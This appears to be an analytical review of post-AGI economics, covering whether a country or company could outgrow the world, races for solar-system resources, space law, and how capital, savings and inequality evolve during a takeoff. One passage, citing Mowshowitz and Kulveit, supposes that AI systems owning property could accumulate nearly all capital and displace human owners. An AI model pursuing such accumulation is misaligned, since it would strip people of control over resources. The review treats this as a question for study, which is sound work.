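Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try it. He is unsure whether anyone will try, or how much effort it would take.

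The last objection Davidson considers is that members of the winning bloc may not trust each other. If 100 people have equal wealth, 51 of them can trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson finds two replies persuasive. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply doesn't apply to an alliance of countries, because it has no government above its members.

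Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson that leaving military force out of his analysis was a serious gap. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons stop the US from dominating either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. Extreme growth might eventually produce a defence against nuclear attack, but until then, a country that fell behind could lose nearly all of its share of world output and still keep its independence if its nuclear arsenal was secure.

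### Whether one company could do it

A company could coordinate better than a country and would leak less, but it would start from a much smaller base. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end, more than everyone else combined.

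Davidson considers this possible but unlikely, because he expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives, and because a government would have strong security reasons to intervene. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances somewhat, because he decided the nine months should be counted from the end of the software explosion, when AI would be much better at designing robots. Accelerating growth would also help. Capital that at first doubled every 2.4 months would grow enough in nine months if its growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital.

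The next table shows what various actors would need in order to match the rest of the world if it stood still.

| Starting position | Doublings needed | Doubling time needed with a six-month lead | Lead needed if the actor doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country with 25% of world output | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 1.6 years |
| A country with 5% of world output | 4.2 | 6 weeks | 4.2 years |
| A company with $1 trillion of capital against $400 trillion | 8.6 | 3 weeks | 8.6 years |

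A six-month lead isn't enough for any of the three at Binder's pace of roughly one doubling a year, but it would be enough for all of them if robots could double their numbers every fortnight.

### If software stalls while factories are still multiplying

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in an exchange with Davidson that rivals could not keep up with an intelligence explosion by copying, because people copy at human speed. If AI let the leader develop technology 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers who took a year to understand a new product would by then be a century of ordinary progress behind. Spying would also become harder, since AI systems would replace the employees who now leak secrets.

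Davidson replied that other countries would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo answered that their AI would be months out of date. Davidson agreed that this could matter a great deal. He estimated that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, much smarter and thinking four times as fast, so German engineers with second-best AI might be too slow.

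However, the software explosion has to run out at some point. Davidson pointed out that laggards would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and could use it to catch up if the industrial explosion still had many years to go. Kokotajlo agreed that they might in that case, or nearly. But he expects the two explosions to overlap. He thinks that by the time the laggards' AI was good enough, the leader would control more than half of the capital that mattered for further growth, and might also have spent those months sabotaging its rivals. He thinks even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world from a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

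They also disagreed about the bargaining power of existing companies. Davidson suggested that ASML could turn down a bad offer and wait six months to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought that the leader could buy ASML, poach its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson expected that winning over the suppliers would take many months, which the leader could hardly spare.

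Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly factories and robots will multiply in the first months after the software explosion. Binder's simulation of the build-out supports Davidson, because electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time. At that rate, a six-month lead puts the leader only 9% ahead. But Binder assumed 2017 technology, and Kokotajlo argues that superintelligent engineers would quickly replace it. Davidson himself said it was hard to know whether capital could double in under three months that early.

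### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Once growth on Earth reaches its limits, laggards can catch up. Davidson notes that a leader could prevent this by taking unowned resources first.

Sunlight is by far the largest of these. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so an economy that captured all the sun's energy could grow about a billionfold if it had enough raw materials. Davidson imagines a country that temporarily produces 90% of world output and uses this lead to claim 90% of the solar system. Other countries could later copy all its technology, but it would still have 90% of the energy. *How to make the future better* argues for space governance partly because a company or country could otherwise turn a temporary advantage into "permanent material superiority".

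The doubling time determines how soon the claims would matter. Humanity's present energy use would have to double 44 times to match the sun's total output, and at most about 14 times to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

| Energy use doubles every | Time to outgrow all sunlight reaching Earth | Time to outgrow the sun |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | about 330 years | about 1,000 years |
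| year | 14 years | 44 years |
| month | 14 months | 3.7 years |
| week | 14 weeks | 10 months |

After 37 of the 44 doublings, the economy would still be using less than 1% of the sun's output. If the economy doubled every year, governments would have almost four decades to agree on how to divide that output before sunlight in space became scarce, or about three years if it doubled every month. Competition for the most convenient asteroids and orbits could begin much sooner.

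### Whether the first mover takes everything

Suppose two countries build solar collectors in space, each doubling its total every year, and one starts a year before the other. The leader always has twice as many collectors as the laggard. When no sunlight is left to claim, the leader has two-thirds of it and the laggard has one-third. The lead is then permanent, but it is still two to one. To get nearly everything, the leader needs either a lead of many doublings or some way to keep others out.

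*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space governance, argues that the first mover might gain an advantage. Its example is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. The first collectors power machines that mine asteroids for material to build more collectors. The essay estimates that the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so if one actor started with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Collectors near the sun also shade those farther out, so rivals might compete for lower and lower orbits until their equipment began to overheat. The actor with the best design might then win.

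A major government could easily afford the $40 billion needed to catch up. Secrecy would make a long lead more likely, but even the essay gives only a 20% chance that someone could disguise such a project as ordinary asteroid mining, and not for long. One commenter objected that no country with the necessary technology would let a rival start a year ahead. The commenter also calculated that machines that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, whereas the essay allows 20 to 60 years for a complete swarm. Davidson added that growth on Earth might decide the contest before anyone needed to go to space.

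Control of rocket launches is a more immediate advantage. SpaceX could give the US about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, according to the notes to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). Early arrivals could take scarce orbital slots, learn from more attempts and build with material they don't have to launch from Earth. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking spacecraft, or by attacking launch sites. Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the US to develop the means to dominate space but choose not to use them.

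A leader might also try to trap its rivals on Earth by filling nearby orbits with debris, but this probably wouldn't work. A rocket leaving Earth spends only about eight minutes in the crowded zone, and Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates its current chance of a fatal collision at about one in two million. If debris became 500,000 times as dangerous, which is close to the worst case after a runaway series of collisions, 78% of launches would still get through. Stopping ordinary rockets would take around a million tons of debris, even at the most effective sizes and altitudes, compared with the roughly 15,000 tons of human-made objects now in orbit. Better shielding would raise the amount needed. The main remaining worry is that a country could set up a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and then deliberately scatter fine debris behind it.

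### Why a head start matters differently between the stars

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that exponential growth cannot continue beyond the solar system, because every colony takes up room. If colonists travel at nearly the speed of light, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of the travel time, so it grows by about 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a millennium.

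In this kind of growth, the proportional advantage of a head start shrinks over time. A civilisation that leaves one year before another will have reached 33% more space ten years after the second sets out, but only 0.3% more after 1,000 years. The same head start could be decisive, however, if the first to arrive at a star owns it. If both civilisations leave from the same place at the same speed, the earlier one will reach every star a year before the other and get them all. The later one can get stars only by travelling faster.

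Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates what that would take. He assumes that both sides have reached the limits of technology and can convert matter into energy. He also assumes that nobody can profitably conquer a settled star, because its owners could destroy the resources first. If a civilisation turns a fraction *f* of its material into probes and uses the rest to propel them, their top speed is

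*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Using 28% of the material for probes gives 96% of light speed, and using 14% gives 99%. Over a billion light years, the faster probe arrives about 32 million years earlier.

For a very distant target, leaving a year early can matter much less than sending a slightly faster probe. Waiting for a faster probe is worthwhile whenever it saves more time on the journey than the wait takes. For a target a billion light years away, Sandberg finds that a gain of one billionth of the speed of light justifies a wait of about a year.

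The side with more resources therefore wins, and can win completely. It sends probes as heavy as its rival's to the same targets and uses its surplus to make them faster. The weaker side could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of the best targets, but if the stronger side finds out, it can do the same. Secrecy and early launches are the weaker side's best options. Once everyone's probes travel as fast as dust and radiation allow, extra resources no longer make them faster, and the outcome depends partly on luck.

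A weaker side can also win if the stronger one makes a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes straight to a destination 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. Its rival, limited to 55% of light speed, would need 361 years. If the rival settles nearby stars first and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend between seven and 40 years collecting resources.

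If Sandberg's assumptions hold, a few months' lead during the takeoff could affect who owns distant galaxies by deciding who controls most of the solar system. A country with 51% of the sun's energy would have an advantage over one with 49% in every later race. This advantage is a much stronger reason to care about resource shares than the chance to launch a spacecraft slightly earlier. The argument also depends on two factions staying rivals, and still wanting everything, until they reach the limits of technology.

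### What racing wastes

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers what happens if nobody can enforce property rights at the frontier. Colonies settle at "oases", such as stars, build up resources and send out "seeds" to found new colonies. Let *R* be the resources that a colony can spend on seeds, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the edge of settlement, where empty oases are plentiful, each colony founds

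*R* / (*C* × *A*)

new ones on average.

If each frontier colony founded more than one successor on average, some colonists could accept slower growth in exchange for moving outwards faster. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Competition keeps pushing up the speed until each frontier colony founds an average of only one successor. If a colony launches a million seeds, on average 999,999 of them fail, so nearly all the resources that frontier colonies put into seeds are lost.

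Sandberg is much less pessimistic. In his scenario, probes make very long journeys, so there are few generations in which competition could favour the most reckless. A civilisation also needs only a small part of the space it can reach to power the fastest practical probes. Waste becomes serious if rivals at the speed limit send vast numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of success, or if they fight. Sandberg thinks that resources could be up to 10³⁰ times more useful in the very distant future than they are now, so a conflict that used them up early could destroy almost all of their value.

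In both models, leaving home too early is a mistake. In Hanson's, colonists who want to stay at the frontier don't set out until growth at home has begun to slow. While an economy still doubles every year, anyone who waits another year can launch about twice as many seeds.

Hanson and Sandberg describe different degrees of competition, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. If everyone delayed together to arrange this coordination, they would lose little.

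### What space law says about ownership

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, including the Moon and asteroids, but has no explicit rule about who owns material mined there. Pirate Wires (2026) describes the treaty as a ban on both ownership and extraction and calls for its end, but the US government reads it differently. American law allows companies to own what they extract, and so do the Artemis Accords, principles that the US has persuaded many other countries to sign. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* also cites the Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions, whose operators kept the asteroid material they brought back and met little opposition.

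Under the US interpretation of space law, a company cannot own an asteroid but can own everything it removes from one. This distinction hardly matters when machines take asteroids apart to make solar collectors. The essay also finds no law against building a Dyson swarm.

Companies may also gain control of places without formally owning them. According to a summary of research from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), private decisions about safety zones on the Moon or claims to resources could soon resemble acts of government. The researchers want the US to keep alternative launch providers in business so that its dependence on one company doesn't become irreversible.

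*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes creating new international institutions with built-in expiry dates. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and members started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. This arrangement made it easier for other countries to join. According to Phenomenal World (2026), however, Intelsat made the US the main agenda-setter in satellite regulation and helped it turn claims on orbital positions into internationally recognised access. A country that is ahead when the rules are written may get rules that suit it.

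Rivals have the best chance of a fair agreement while they don't know who will win. If the US and China each had a 50% chance of controlling the whole solar system, both might prefer a guaranteed half, since the first half would help either country's people much more than the second. Once one had pulled far ahead, it would have little reason to accept the same terms. It might also break an earlier promise, so an agreement would need enforcement that still worked after one side had become much stronger.

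## How wealth held at the transition grows afterwards

Money invested before the transition could grow enormously, but so could everyone else's. The case for saving early therefore depends on whether savers want more wealth in absolute terms or a larger share of total resources.

### A hundredfold gain on small savings

In an Astral Codex Ten essay on moon ownership, Scott Alexander told anxious software engineers that they would be fine even if a few oligarchs captured the future. He reasoned that some of the likely oligarchs have promised to give away part of their wealth, so the engineers would at worst own a moon. He later decided the tone was wrong and made the argument more plainly in *Open Thread 415*.

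If AI doesn't transform the economy, human labour keeps its value and no new underclass forms. If it does, even a small investment grows large. After 100-fold growth, which Alexander compares to the Industrial Revolution, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million, and after millionfold growth it becomes $25 billion. Growing 100-fold takes about 156 years at 3% a year, but less than seven years if output doubles annually.

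Alexander agrees that people need enough savings to last through the transition, because some may lose their jobs long before the economy has grown 100-fold. He also accepts that the very richest might have options nobody else has. Between those extremes, he thinks turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one would bring someone little besides pride.

His example works only if savings keep pace with the economy. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect company dividends to rise but warn that share prices could fall, because investors pay less today for a dollar of future dividends when interest rates go up. Many people also hold the wrong assets to keep pace. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house isn't used to make chips, robots or energy.

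### Why a high return can be a reason to save less

Relative risk aversion, written η, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If someone consumes an amount *c*, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−η) to them. Doubling their consumption halves that value if η is 1, quarters it if η is 2, and leaves it unchanged if η is 0.

Suppose a person invests *W* dollars and each dollar grows into *R* dollars, which they spend after the transition. They then consume *RW*. Saving one more dollar gives them *R* more dollars to spend, so its value is

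*R* × (*RW*)^(−η) = *R*^(1−η) × *W*^(−η).

The last factor doesn't depend on the return, so a higher return affects the value of saving only through *R*^(1−η), which combines two opposing effects. Each saved dollar buys more, but the saver is also richer by then and benefits less from extra spending. The second effect is stronger when η is greater than 1, so a higher return weakens the case for saving. A higher return strengthens the case when η is less than 1.

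The table shows what happens when savings grow 100-fold. In the last column, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now and later, and cares equally about both periods. They save *R*^((1−η)/η) dollars for every dollar they spend now. If savings didn't grow, anyone with η above zero would save half.

| η | Value of one more saved dollar, compared with no growth | Share of the sum saved |
|---|---|---|
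| 3 | one ten-thousandth | 4% |
| 2 | one hundredth | 9% |
| 1 | the same | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 99% |
| 0 | 100 times | all of it |

People who mainly want comforts for themselves belong near the top of the table. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, imagines that everyone has a warehouse full of luxury cars, clothes and food, and robots that cook better than any chef. Anyone who likes concerts even slightly would then rather have one ticket than double everything else again. If satisfaction from goods like those in the warehouse has an upper limit, η must eventually exceed 1.

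Alexander's claim about six and eight figures depends on this assumption. Going from six figures to eight is worth exactly as much as going from four to six if η is 1, but only a hundredth as much if η is 2. The formula also supports his exception for the very poor, because *W*^(−η) is very large when *W* is small. If η is 2, an extra dollar of savings is worth 10,000 times as much to someone with $25,000 as to someone with $2.5 million.

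People who care about rank are close to the middle row. If everyone's savings grow 100-fold, an extra dollar saved today buys the same fraction of total wealth as it would have without growth. Trammell calls the things people buy to outdo each other "contest goods", and his examples include lawyers, advertising and religious missions. When everyone spends twice as much on such a contest, each unit of spending typically does about half as much for the buyer, which corresponds to an η of 1. War may be different, because if the larger army almost always wins, an extra robot soldier could be just as valuable when every army is 100 times bigger. That corresponds to an η of 0.

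Some altruists also belong in the bottom row. A total utilitarian wants the largest sum of happiness, and if capital can run happy artificial minds, the millionth mind adds as much to that sum as the first. In Trammell's model, a utilitarian buys personal comforts until a further unit of capital would do more good as a new mind, then spends the rest on minds. By contrast, growth may make the poor richer too, in which case each later dollar spent on relieving poverty does less. People who want to live for thousands of years or expand their own brains might also keep finding valuable uses for money.

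The return depends on what the saver wants to buy. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell supposed that one robot could build 100 robots within a year. The return would be about 10,000% measured in robots, but if the price of robots fell by 99%, the investor could afford no more ballet performances than before. The same investment may therefore have a very different *R* for someone saving for robot-built goods than for someone saving for human company.

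### How patience changes shares

If all owners earn the same return and reinvest the same fraction of it, their shares of the world's wealth never change, so a fast takeoff does not by itself concentrate wealth. Someone who starts with 1% still has 1% after total wealth has doubled ten times, whether that takes ten months or two centuries.

Differences in saving change owners' shares of wealth, and shares change faster when returns are high. Suppose one owner reinvests 90% of returns and another reinvests 80%. At a return of 50% a year, their fortunes grow by 45% and 40% a year. The ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.45/1.40 each year, so it doubles in about 20 years. At a return of 5%, the fortunes grow by 4.5% and 4%, and the ratio takes about 144 years to double.

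A patient latecomer can therefore overtake an early owner much sooner when growth is fast. The next table shows how long a latecomer who reinvests 90% takes to catch an early owner who reinvests 80%. The last column shows how much the early owner's fortune has grown by then.

| The early owner starts with | Time at a 5% return | Time at a 50% return | Growth of the early owner's fortune at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
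| twice as much | 144 years | 20 years | 770-fold |
| 10 times as much | 480 years | 66 years | 4 billion-fold |
| 100 times as much | 960 years | 131 years | 15 billion billion-fold |

The last column matters because growth has limits. If wealth rose in step with energy use, an early owner earning a 50% return would reach the limit set by the sun's output after about 90 years. By then the latecomer would have gained 24-fold on the early owner, enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage but not a hundredfold one. After that, a patient owner could increase their share of wealth only by buying assets from people who spent more than their income.

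The duration of fast growth therefore matters as much as its rate. If growth at 50% stopped after ten years, the same difference in saving would change the ratio by only 42%, and the final distribution would depend largely on the starting one.

### Why automation removes an old correction

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich save more and earn higher returns than other people, so inequality tends to grow until a war, a heavy tax or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in an automated future.

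In Trammell and Patel's explanation, capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is plenty of the other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. As the rich accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less, while wages rise because workers have more tools. If returns fall fast enough, owners as a group receive a smaller share of total income. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own the only oases in a desert and keep digging new ones. Eventually water is so plentiful that the owners' combined earnings fall, and everyone who drinks it benefits.

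The evidence fits this account of the past fairly well. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners rather than workers, has stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries for most of their modern history. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the US. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

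Robots that can do every job would substitute for workers. Each new robot supplies its own labor, so the return on capital need not fall as robots multiply. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%. Workers no longer gain when the rich accumulate capital, and the wealth gap between someone who saves 90% of their income and someone who saves 80% compounds with nothing to offset it.

Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held their wealth as shares in one fund that owned everything, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to 0.75.

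Actual ownership of the most useful capital is even less equal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest figure on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient would settle there only if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided large losses, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. If the rich save a larger fraction or earn higher returns, inequality keeps growing.

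Countries would diverge for the same reason. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and know-how for workers who lacked them. Trammell and Patel expect that once machines no longer need workers, a country's relative income will depend mainly on how much capital per person it had at the start. Natural resources would help only a little, because they earn about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

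### Who can buy the fastest-growing companies

Large investors tend to earn higher returns because they can afford better advice and can buy into companies that aren't open to the public. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private. Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. They attribute the change largely to companies whose value lies in secret technology, which outsiders find hard to assess. If a few people came to own nearly everything, companies would also have less reason to go public, because everyone else's savings would be too small to justify the effort.

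Recent events have weakened this part of the argument. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it followed in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Index funds and retirement accounts should gradually give many other Americans a stake.

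Trammell was less worried by June. He told Patel that buying a broad slice of the economy is "already not that hard", since private firms make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon.

Public investors still got in late, because Anthropic was already worth well over $1 trillion when it listed (Marketplace, *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Founders, employees and private investors had collected the earlier gains. People with access to the offering also had an advantage on the first day. The company sold 980 million shares at a price that works out at about $83 each, and the stock began trading at $111.50 (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). From then on, an ordinary shareholder earns the same percentage return as a billionaire who holds the same stock.

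This supports Alexander's advice not to panic about joining an AI company. He argues that employees' main advantage over outsiders is stock, which outsiders can also buy, either directly or through companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that own part of an AI lab. But an early employee may have received shares when the company was worth a hundredth of its present value, and outsiders can't buy at that price now. Alexander also advises against putting 75% of one's savings into a single company, whether or not one works there.

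### Heirs, trusts and the Kelly rule

Today, young people without inheritances can build up wealth by working. Trammell and Patel point out that this stops being possible when wages become a negligible part of income. A family that spends its fortune then cannot earn it back by working, and a child's place in the wealth distribution depends on how much wealth the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on.

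Great fortunes have often disappeared this way. In the interview, Trammell argued that some people in the past wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds existed, even careful heirs struggled to keep up with the economy, because a few companies produced most of the growth and a family could easily miss them.

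Trammell and Patel expect owners to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and perhaps of AI systems that can commit to a plan more reliably than people. Charitable foundations could grow for the same reason. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. This leaves a foundation that earns 5% with little or no room to grow, but one that earned 50% could still grow by about 45% a year.

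Long-run shares also depend on how much risk owners take. The Kelly rule gives the stake in a risky investment that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is the goal of someone with an η of 1. Suppose that each year a venture either triples the money put into it or loses it all, with equal chances, for an average gain of 50%.

| Share of wealth staked each year | In a good year, wealth is multiplied by | In a bad year, wealth is multiplied by | Typical growth per year |
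|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter (the Kelly rule) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6% |
| Half | 2 | 0.5 | none |
| Everything | 3 | 0 | ruin |

An investor who stakes everything every time has the highest average wealth, but has only about a one in a thousand chance of having anything left after ten years. Trammell and Patel state a general version of this result. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who follow something close to the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. This is a problem for the utilitarian with an η of 0, who wants to maximise average wealth and would therefore stake everything each time.

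Trammell and Patel conclude that the earth will belong to the people who start out richest, save the most, invest in roughly this way and can bind themselves and their heirs to continue. They advise anyone else who wants a large share to accumulate capital early, get into promising private companies and take unusual risks. They warn that such a person will probably go bust, but call it the "only hope of catching up". That claim is too strong for someone who starts slightly behind owners who spend freely, since saving more than they do could be enough to close a twofold gap within 20 years at a 50% return. It is more reasonable for someone with $100,000 who wants to overtake someone with $100 billion.

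### Whether capital takes all the income

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but he doubts that the share would reach 100%. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he describes two ways it could reach that level. Machines might replace people perfectly in every task, so that labour was worth nothing. Alternatively, labour might keep some value while capital grew without limit, so that labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

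The second route requires capital to stay profitable however much of it there is. Investors have to replace machines that wear out or become obsolete, and they want some reward for waiting. Albrecht compares the capital stock to a leaky bucket, because a larger stock loses more to depreciation each year. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, new capital must earn at least 33% a year. Once it earns less, accumulation stops. Capital's share of income might then level off at 70% or 80%.

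Obsolescence matters because it comes from the same progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers. Next year's better chip reduces the value of this year's chip. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year.

An automated economy that doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate, would easily exceed Albrecht's 33% threshold. His objection becomes stronger later, when land, energy or materials run short, so it bears more on how the process ends than on whether wealth concentrates during the takeoff. But whether capital's share of income reaches 70% or 100% matters to people who enter the transition with no capital. If the economy grew 100-fold while labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, total wages would still rise 50-fold, and workers could save some of them.

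Labour could also keep a large share because people want some things from other people. Trammell illustrates this with a person whose satisfaction from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human services is

10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. But people tire of them as they become plentiful, and their price falls faster than their quantity rises. If each person always has one unit of human services, those services account for 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

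Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described some evidence for such preferences in the interview with Patel. In an experiment with real money, people offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers valued a connection with the artist. The experiment shows that a preference for human work exists, but not how much of the economy it could support.

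Trammell still expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run. He suggests that a Mongolian living centuries ago might have predicted that, in an age of abundance, people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and transport by horse, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact people invented countless new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny fraction of spending. He also notes that even one very rich person who always wants more capital could push labour's share towards zero, because that person would save the most and eventually own nearly everything.

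Imas replied that most people accumulate wealth partly to win admiration, and then spend it, as the industrialists who built libraries did. He conceded that if wealth became concentrated enough, a few exceptions might decide the outcome.

In the formal model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the path of inequality depends on whether AI still needs human thinking. If it does, AI is only a tool, and inequality rises at first but then falls back towards its earlier level. If it doesn't, all income eventually goes to physical capital and inequality increases. Inequality may temporarily rise above its long-run level, because AI is less evenly distributed than physical capital.

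### Whether people remain the owners

In *Dos Capital*, a reply from early 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, including several they never state. But he doubts their assumptions that people will go on owning most of the capital, that human owners will keep making sensible decisions when machines far outthink them, and that property rights will last.

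His most damaging point is that if AI systems could own property, the best of them would be more patient than any human, better at judging risk and better able to stick to a plan. By Trammell and Patel's own reasoning, those systems would end up with nearly everything. In a comment on the original essay, Jan Kulveit argued that human investors couldn't protect themselves by buying a bit of everything, because rapid change would keep creating new kinds of capital that AI systems understood first. He expects the human share to fall to roughly zero.

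How quickly the AI systems' share of capital grew would depend mostly on returns. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital and people have the rest. If both earn 50% a year, but the AI systems reinvest all their returns while people reinvest 90%, the AI systems need about 136 years to own half. If both reinvest 90% of their returns, but the AI systems earn 100% a year and people earn 50%, it takes 17 years.

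People would be about 550 times richer at the end of those 17 years, even though their share had fallen from 99% to half. Mowshowitz would welcome such a bargain if it held. He cares more about how much people can consume than about how much others have, and writes that he would gladly let someone else own galaxies in return for 1,000 times his present wealth and an end to ageing. Patel considers extreme inequality hard to justify even if everyone is rich. Mowshowitz does accept one reason to worry about shares, which is that great wealth tends to become political power, which can be used to rewrite the rules of ownership.

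## Whether households gain by saving more before the transition

A household that expects human labour to lose its value can save more now or wait until the takeoff has begun. Waiting works only if the takeoff lasts long enough, so the case for saving early depends on the speed of growth as well as its size.

### The same growth over six months or ten years

Suppose assets grow 100-fold during a takeoff in economic output. A dollar invested on the first day becomes $100 whether the takeoff lasts six months or ten years. People with nothing to invest on the first day are much better off with the longer takeoff, because they can keep earning and saving for longer.

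The table is for a worker who starts with nothing and saves $10,000 a year while assets grow at a steady rate. The first dollars saved grow almost 100-fold, and the last hardly grow at all. The average dollar grows about 21-fold however long the takeoff lasts, but a longer takeoff gives the worker more dollars to invest.

| Length of takeoff | Saved along the way | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|
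| 6 months | $5,000 | $107,000 |
| 2 years | $20,000 | $430,000 |
| 10 years | $100,000 | $2.1 million |
| 30 years | $300,000 | $6.4 million |

A worker who has saved $10,000 when the takeoff begins turns it into $1 million in every row. That one year of earlier saving is worth nine times as much as everything the worker can save during a six-month takeoff, but less than half as much as everything they can save during a ten-year takeoff.

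If the worker loses the job halfway through the ten years, the final sum falls only from $2.1 million to about $2 million, because most of it comes from the early savings. People who start saving late do even better if growth accelerates. If assets doubled in the first five years and then grew 50-fold in the next five, a dollar saved at the halfway point would grow 50-fold, compared with tenfold under steady growth. A long takeoff also gives people time to move their money out of assets that aren't keeping up, such as an ordinary house.

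A long takeoff is worse, however, for someone who loses all their wages at the start. A household that spends $50,000 a year would need about $5,400 in assets to get through a six-month takeoff and $107,000 to get through a ten-year one, even if its savings earned the full return. If it held cash, it would need $25,000 for the six months and $500,000 for the ten years.

### A race to control AI labour

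Households have a stronger reason to save before the transition in the economist Caleb Maresca's model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). Maresca assumes that transformative AI arrives on a single date and takes over all human work. From then on, the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it.

All households in the model start with the same wealth and beliefs. Each year they divide their income between consumption, capital (claims on productive assets that firms rent) and bonds (loans between households). They can foresee everything except when the AI will arrive.

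The amount of AI labour equals the human labour it replaces and never changes. If household *i* owns capital *kᵢ* on the arrival date and the average household owns *K*, household *i* permanently receives

*lᵢ* = (*kᵢ*/*K*)^λ / average of (*kⱼ*/*K*)^λ over all households *j*.

The parameter λ measures how strongly a household's wealth affects its share of AI labour. When λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one a robot that earned the household's old wage. When λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. The next table shows how much AI labour a household gets relative to the average if nearly everyone else owns the average amount of capital.

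| λ | Half the average capital | 10% more than average | Twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.46 | 16 |

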